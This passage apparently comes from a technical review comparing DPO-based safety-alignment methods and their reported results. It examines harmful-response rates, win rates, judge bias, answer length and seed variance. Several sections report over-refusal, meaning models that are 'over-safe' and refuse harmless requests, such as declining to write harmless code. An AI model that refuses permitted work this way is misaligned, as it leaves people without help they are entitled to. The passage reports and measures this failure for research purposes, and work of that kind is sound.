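| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |

The average over all test prompts is about 22%, far from the rate in most of these categories. A larger margin for every pair would strengthen the training signal on fraud, but also on hate speech, where the model already does fairly well.

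Cat-DPO makes safety a separate constraint for each harm category and gives each category its own margin, which becomes stricter while the model still fails in that category. As a simple illustration, suppose training regularly checks each category and adds to its margin ten times the amount by which its harmful response rate exceeds 10%. After one check, the margin for fraud would grow by 2.6, and the margin for hate speech would stay at zero. At *h* = 2, a fraud pair would then have a gradient weight of 0.65, compared with 0.12 for a hate-speech pair.

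An adaptive margin can't replace missing data. Professional advice makes up 1.3% of the training prompts in the table, and when *h* is 0, even an unlimited margin only doubles a pair's weight, from 0.5 to 1. The margin helps more after the model has learned to rank those few pairs, because it keeps them influential. Some high rates may also reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. A stricter margin for unqualified advice could make a model refuse ordinary questions about health or law.

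### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust the chosen and rejected answers separately. They measure how uncertain the model is about each next token in an answer, first without the prompt and then with it. The average drop in uncertainty, *I*, estimates how much information the prompt and the answer share. The researchers treat a high value as a sign that the model understands the answer well and may overfit to it. The weights on the chosen and rejected answers are

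$$a = \frac{2I_r^{\alpha}}{I_c^{\alpha}+I_r^{\alpha}}, \qquad b = \frac{2I_c^{\alpha}}{I_c^{\alpha}+I_r^{\alpha}}$$

with α = 1.5. If the prompt reduces uncertainty by 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. Another factor rescales the loss to keep the pair's overall gradient weight the same as in standard DPO, so the update is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\big[a\,\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - b\,\nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

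On harmful prompts, the safe answer tended to have the higher *I*, so Balanced DPO usually pushes the model less towards the safe answer and more away from the harmful one. GAW-PO does the opposite, since it reduces the penalty on rejected answers. When *b* is larger than *a*, the model can also lower its loss by making both answers less likely by the same amount. Balanced DPO could therefore make the model less likely to write the safe answer, though the results below show no sign that this made it less safe.

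To test their premise, the researchers split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into a balanced half, where the two answers had similar values of *I*, and an unbalanced half, where the values differed more. Standard DPO produced larger reward gaps on the unbalanced half, but Mistral 7B gave safe responses more often after training on the balanced half. The difference was 1.3 points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's harmful prompts.

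They then trained three models on all the pairs. Averaging their results on StrongReject, XSTest's harmful prompts and two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR, gives these rates of safe responses:

| Model | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 83.8% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 69.6% | 79.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 76.8% | 74.3% | 80.5% |

Balanced DPO did best on every test for all three models, and its scores on general tests were close to DPO's. Training Qwen with it took 1.9 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO. On StrongReject, the new weights alone raised Qwen's safe responses from 84.0% to 85.3%, and the rescaling alone raised them to 86.6%. Using both raised them to 92.0%, a gain about twice the sum of the two separate gains.

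The comparison doesn't test SafeDPO's relabelling, because every harmful prompt in the training data already had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. On these pairs, SafeDPO could only add its margin. Zhao and colleagues also used only the harmful prompts in XSTest, so Balanced DPO's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single DPO loss with two objectives, one that teaches refusal and another that makes the model unlearn harmful content.

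### What a single trade-off weight hides

Other methods combine helpfulness *r* and estimated harm *c* into one score, *r* − λ*c*, where λ is the trade-off weight. C-DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), relabels pairs using such a score and needs pre-trained preference functions to compute it.

The same λ can have very different effects in different methods. Kim and colleagues tested two methods of this type on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, using the same helpfulness scale as for SafeDPO. With PeCAN, raising λ from 0.15 to 1 increased harmless answers from 48% to 88% but cut helpfulness from 5.4 to 0.9. With MoCAN, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 increased harmless answers only from 40.5% to 49.8%, and helpfulness was 6.0 at both values.

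An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a negative cost means an answer is safe, and training requires an average cost of at most zero. A model that gives 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 averages −0.49, so it meets the requirement despite the very harmful answer. SafeDPO's ban avoids this problem in theory. But its yes-or-no labels don't record severity, so a slightly inappropriate joke and instructions for a weapon get the same margin.

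Putting more weight on safety doesn't always make a model safer. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that adding high-quality safety data doesn't consistently improve safety and tends to reduce general ability. It also describes many existing models as "over-safe" because they refuse harmless requests too often.

A model can be both too cautious and too permissive. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained with standard DPO on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data refused to write a harmless piece of code but still produced harmful content. More weight on safety might stop the harmful content, but it would probably make the unnecessary refusals worse.

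## Helpfulness and harmful outputs compared with standard DPO

SafeDPO and Cat-DPO use safety labels to decide how to treat each pair. General soft-label and noise-robust methods don't have these labels, so they apply the same loss to a choice between two pasta recipes as to a choice between a refusal and bomb-making instructions. They can make a model less harmful only by learning the recorded preferences better. Most tests on helpful and harmless dialogue use win rates, which measure harm only indirectly.

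### What the scores measure

For a win rate on harmlessness prompts, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the less harmful one. It has to choose even if both answers are refusals or both are dangerous. Suppose a reference model refuses 100 dangerous requests. Model A refuses 95 more politely than the reference and gives instructions for the other five. Model B refuses all 100, but more curtly than the reference. If the judge prefers polite refusals, A wins 95% of its comparisons with the reference and B wins none, although only A gives harmful answers.

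To measure the harmful response rate, a classifier or a person judges each answer separately, so how a model refuses doesn't affect its score. But a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Detecting over-refusal requires a third test with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Ordinary helpfulness prompts probably reveal only severe over-refusal, because few of them look dangerous.

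A win rate can set an upper bound on the harmful response rate. If every reference answer is safe and the judge never prefers a harmful answer to a safe one, each harmful answer counts as a loss. A model that wins 78% of comparisons then gives harmful answers to at most 22% of the prompts. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 22%, so a gain of two or three points in win rate might reflect fewer harmful answers or just nicer refusals.

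### GDPO on helpful and harmless dialogue

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes tests on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The researchers trained PaLM 2 XS on the more evenly matched pairs they had built from each data set. PaLM 2 Large then compared the trained models' answers with its own and with GPT-4's, on 1,639 helpfulness prompts and 1,614 harmlessness prompts:

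| Method | Helpful, vs PaLM 2 Large | Harmless, vs PaLM 2 Large | Helpful, vs GPT-4 | Harmless, vs GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.6% | 62.8% | 5.7% | 31.5% |
| DPO | 86.2% | 75.4% | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| cDPO | 83.3% | 75.0% | 16.1% | 39.5% |
| GDPO | 88.9% | 77.7% | 19.8% | 43.3% |
| IPO | 91.1% | 80.4% | 21.7% | 43.4% |
| IPO, soft target | 90.2% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| GIPO | 92.6% | 87.2% | 21.9% | 51.9% |

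GDPO beat DPO in all four columns. Against PaLM 2 Large, it led by 2.7 points on helpfulness and 2.3 on harmlessness. The choice of prompts alone gives these leads standard errors of roughly 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the lead on harmlessness could be chance. cDPO trailed DPO on helpfulness against PaLM 2 Large and on harmlessness against GPT-4, and was about level with it in the other two columns.

These small differences partly reflect the choice of opponent, because two models can beat the same reference equally often and still differ in quality. In direct comparisons between trained models, the geometric versions beat their counterparts about 70% of the time, averaged over all data sets.

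Adding a soft target to IPO raised its win rate against PaLM 2 Large by 1.5 points on harmlessness and lowered it by 0.9 points on helpfulness. The results against GPT-4 show the same pattern, but their harmlessness figures are doubtful. IPO and ROPO have identical scores, as do soft-target IPO and the geometric version of ROPO, which suggests a copying error.

The gain on harmlessness also disappeared with different training data. When trained on Anthropic's original pairs, where most soft labels are close to 0.5 or 1, soft-target IPO won 60.5% of harmlessness comparisons against PaLM 2 Large, compared with 62.6% for plain IPO and 62.8% for the starting model.

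The choice of data affected harmlessness more than the choice of loss did. Standard DPO's harmlessness win rate rose almost nine points, from 66.5% with the original pairs to 75.4% with the new ones, while GDPO's lead over DPO on the original pairs was 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from the new pairs' resemblance to the test, because one answer in each pair came from PaLM 2 Large, which was also the test opponent. But that can't explain all of it, because DPO's win rate against GPT-4 rose by a similar amount.

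### One model for both goals

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the table belong to separate models, one trained on each data set. A model trained only on the Harmless data might learn to answer everything with "I don't know", and its harmlessness score wouldn't reveal this. A real assistant has to do both, so an appendix to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes models trained on the two data sets together:

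| Method | Helpful, vs PaLM 2 Large | Harmless, vs PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| DPO | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| cDPO | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| GDPO | 74.1% | 73.7% |

Here cDPO beat DPO on both measures. The researchers suggest that soft labels reduce over-optimization when preferences conflict, as when one data set favors detail and the other favors short refusals. That is plausible, but cDPO led by only one or two points in a single training run. Combining the data sets hurt every method by far more than that. For example, DPO's helpfulness win rate was almost 15 points lower than with the Helpful data alone.

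The joint test still doesn't measure over-refusal. It shows that the model kept some of its helpfulness on ordinary prompts, but not whether it would refuse a harmless request such as explaining how to kill a process on a computer.

### rDPO on real dialogue labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained two models on Anthropic's dialogues without adding any flips. They measured how often each model's answers beat the chosen answers in the data, and report the improvement over the starting model:

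| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, which matches the results with artificial flips. However, the paper calls these figures a "percentage improvement" without giving the starting win rates, so they could be relative gains or percentage points. If they are percentage points, rDPO leads DPO by 5.4 points on Llama. If they are relative gains and the starting Llama model won, for example, 40% of comparisons, DPO reached 58.3% and rDPO 60.5%, a lead of 2.2 points.

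The sample also looks small. The three Llama figures equal 65/166, 76/166 and 85/166 to the published precision, so rDPO's lead over DPO may amount to as few as nine comparisons, and DPO's lead over cDPO to as few as eleven.

The tuning slightly favoured rDPO, because the researchers chose the flip rate of 0.1 by testing rDPO and then used it for cDPO, which may work better with a different rate. The results combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one number, so they don't show whether rDPO made the model safer.

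### Cleaner reward models and harmful prompts

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues used their reward models for the same dialogues to train Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning. They compared an ordinary reward model with four modified ones: one trained with flipped labels on suspect pairs, one with an adaptive margin, one with both, and one with the margin and label smoothing on suspect pairs.

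GPT-4 compared the final language models' answers to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 aggressive prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which consists of attempts to provoke harmful answers. All four modified reward models gave a clear improvement over the unmodified one on the aggressive prompts and a smaller improvement on the ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that wrong labels may be more common on harmful prompts, so correcting them helps more there. Correcting labels can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the margin-only reward model also did better without correcting any.

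These results don't show how soft labels would compare with standard DPO. The baseline was reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and every reward model in the final comparison that used smoothing also used a margin. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, so a better reward model may have helped more than it would in normal use.

The judge's instructions also combine the two goals. For both sets of questions, the same prompt told GPT-4 to prefer answers that followed the user's instructions better and were more helpful and more harmless. These criteria conflict when the user asks for an insult. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, close to the 93% agreement among the annotators themselves, so it probably resolved such conflicts much as people did. However, with 100 prompts per set, a win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points.

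### A ranking that changes with the model

Cho and colleagues trained five models on UltraFeedback and tested them on 805 prompts from HH-RLHF, the combined Helpful and Harmless data. A reward model compared each method's answers with standard DPO's, so 50% means no difference:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39.1% | 51.5% | 40.8% | – | – |
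| Dr. DPO | 53.9% | 54.1% | 37.6% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| ROPO | 44.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| RE-PO | 54.8% | 51.9% | 36.5% | 56.1% | 52.4% |
| PLC-DPO | 45.8% | 50.1% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% |

Of all the methods tested, RE-PO did best on the smallest model and worst on Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the same family. PLC-DPO did worse than DPO on the smallest model, matched it on Phi-2 and did clearly better on the three largest. The researchers suggest that stronger models produce more informative gaps, making it easier to tell good labels from bad ones. The similar results for the three largest models support this.

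cDPO's results are harder to explain. At the low β of 0.01 used in these runs, cDPO's updates should have been roughly proportional to DPO's. Yet cDPO lost by about ten points on both Qwen models. On UltraFeedback's own prompts, the same two models scored 46.8% and 48.6%, much closer to DPO. Something other than the soft target may be responsible, such as variation between training runs.

The HH-RLHF scores also don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The reward model gives each answer one score, and UltraFeedback mostly teaches general helpfulness. PLC-DPO's 65.4% could come from fuller answers to harmless questions, better refusals, or both.

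Every score is relative to DPO, so a high score can also mean that DPO failed. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on HH-Golden, which replaces the chosen answers in HH-RLHF with better ones. On the HH-RLHF prompts, PLC-DPO beat DPO 99.4% of the time, while RE-PO, Dr. DPO and ROPO had win rates against DPO within about two percentage points of 50%. The PLC-DPO result suggests that the DPO model had broken down on these prompts, and that the models trained with the other three methods had too.

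### Beta tuning

The choice of β can matter more than the choice of loss, as Qu and colleagues found when they trained Llama 3 8B with standard DPO in the LSC-DPO experiments. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.01 more than doubled the win rate. GDPO's dialogue tests used β = 0.1 for DPO and cDPO, and 0.3 for GDPO. These were the best values for DPO and GDPO on the planning task, but 0.1 was the lowest value tried. A smaller β might have improved the DPO baseline by more than GDPO's lead of two or three points, although the best β can differ between models and data sets.

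Using the same β as DPO may also have hurt cDPO's results. A label of 0.9 allows a difference of 22 between the two log-probability ratios at β = 0.1, and 44 at β = 0.05. Lowering β might therefore have reduced cDPO's deficit without changing the labels.

β may also explain GIPO's seven-point lead over IPO on harmlessness. In the standard IPO loss, the best difference between the log-probability ratios is 1/(2β). IPO used β = 1, which gives 0.5, and GIPO used β = 0.5, which gives 1. GIPO's target was therefore twice as far from the reference model, quite apart from its weights on each pair.

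Qu and colleagues trained separate dialogue models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless subsets, with GPT-4 as judge. LSC-DPO, which leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts only β during training, won about 79% of comparisons on the harmless subset and 82–87% on the helpful one. It did better than standard DPO on both subsets with both base models.

### Answer length

None of these dialogue tests adjusts win rates for answer length, and GDPO's setup may have favoured long answers. Its developers asked PaLM 2 Large for "concise" reference answers to both kinds of prompt. They also chose among checkpoints saved just before the trained model's answers began to exceed the maximum length, which suggests they expected answers to grow during training. If the judge tended to pick more detailed answers, a model could beat the concise reference partly by writing more.

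Length can affect harmlessness scores too. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests an alternative is longer than "I can't help with that", and a judge may prefer it even though both are safe. But a longer answer to a dangerous request can include more harmful detail, so it is unclear whether length biases the scores up or down.

Cho and colleagues' results on HH-Golden suggest that length could matter a great deal, depending on which method their "rDPO" baseline is. With Qwen2.5 7B, rDPO beat DPO on 88.9% of the HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 71.0% for PLC-DPO. If rDPO is the length-regularized DPO that they cite, controlling length was enough to achieve this, but if it is Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO, the results would instead support correcting for wrong labels.

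Wang and colleagues sensibly told GPT-4 to ignore length and randomized the order of the answers, but GPT-4 may still have considered length when judging them. Reporting the average length of each model's answers would make it easier to see how much length affected its judgments.

### The judge and the training labels

In GDPO's tests, PaLM 2 Large labelled the training pairs, selected the final checkpoints and judged the results. All the methods trained on its labels, which were rounded to 0 or 1 for DPO. GDPO and cDPO also used the model's confidence in each label, which gave them more information about its preferences. A test with the same model as judge could therefore favour GDPO and cDPO for learning those preferences, even if people wouldn't notice an improvement.

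The check against human judgments covered only plans for everyday goals, so the judge's agreement with humans on what counts as harmful could be higher or lower. The evaluation prompt didn't define harm, so the judge had no stated criterion for deciding whether, for example, a frank answer about drug doses was more harmful than a vague one.

### How much a new seed changes

GDPO's dialogue results and Cho and colleagues' main comparisons come from single training runs. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues trained DPO on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and compared all three models with the first. If only chance separated them, the scores should be near 50%:

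| Test | Average win rate of the three DPO models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 47.6% | 2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 46.9% | 3.1 |
| Vicuna (80 prompts) | 41.3% | 7.8 |

The average includes the first model's comparison with itself, which should be an exact tie, so the other two models must have averaged about 46% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37% on Vicuna. Changing the seed therefore shifted DPO's results by more than GDPO's lead over DPO in the dialogue tests, although the two experiments used different models and judges.

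A lucky or unlucky DPO run also shifts the score of every method compared with it. For Qwen2.5 7B on the HH-RLHF prompts, seven of the eight methods other than PLC-DPO scored below 50%. Those seven may be worse than DPO, or the DPO run may have been unusually good on these prompts. Chance alone probably doesn't explain PLC-DPO's 15-point lead, but cDPO's 1.5-point lead on Phi-2 is too small to interpret.

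### Artificial flips and natural mistakes

Robust methods have larger advantages when researchers flip labels at random than when they use dialogue labels as they are. rDPO recovered all the lost reward in the film-review test but had a much smaller lead on the dialogues. Cho and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B have a similar pattern, measured as average win rates over DPO trained on the same data:

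| Method | Nectar, 30% of labels flipped | HH-RLHF, no added flips |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| ROPO | 69.3% | 53.1% |
| PLC-DPO | 72.3% | 56.5% |

The methods rank in the same order on HH-RLHF, but their advantage over DPO is much smaller. This doesn't necessarily mean that HH-RLHF has few wrong labels. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes that both groups made equally often, about 25% of the labels would be wrong. But some of the disagreement reflects taste, and some mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

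Another problem with HH-RLHF, which correcting labels can't solve, is that its answers come from older models. Cho and colleagues found that every method eventually made Qwen2.5 7B worse, because the training answers were poorer than what the model could already write. The decline came later with PLC-DPO than with the other methods. About 45% of the way through training, PLC-DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0–73.8% for the others.

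Only PLC-DPO's best checkpoint scored above the starting model on those prompts. By that measure, a developer using any of the other methods would have done better not to train on HH-RLHF. If both answers in a pair are worse than the model's own, the model only learns which of the two is better, even if the label has been perfectly corrected.
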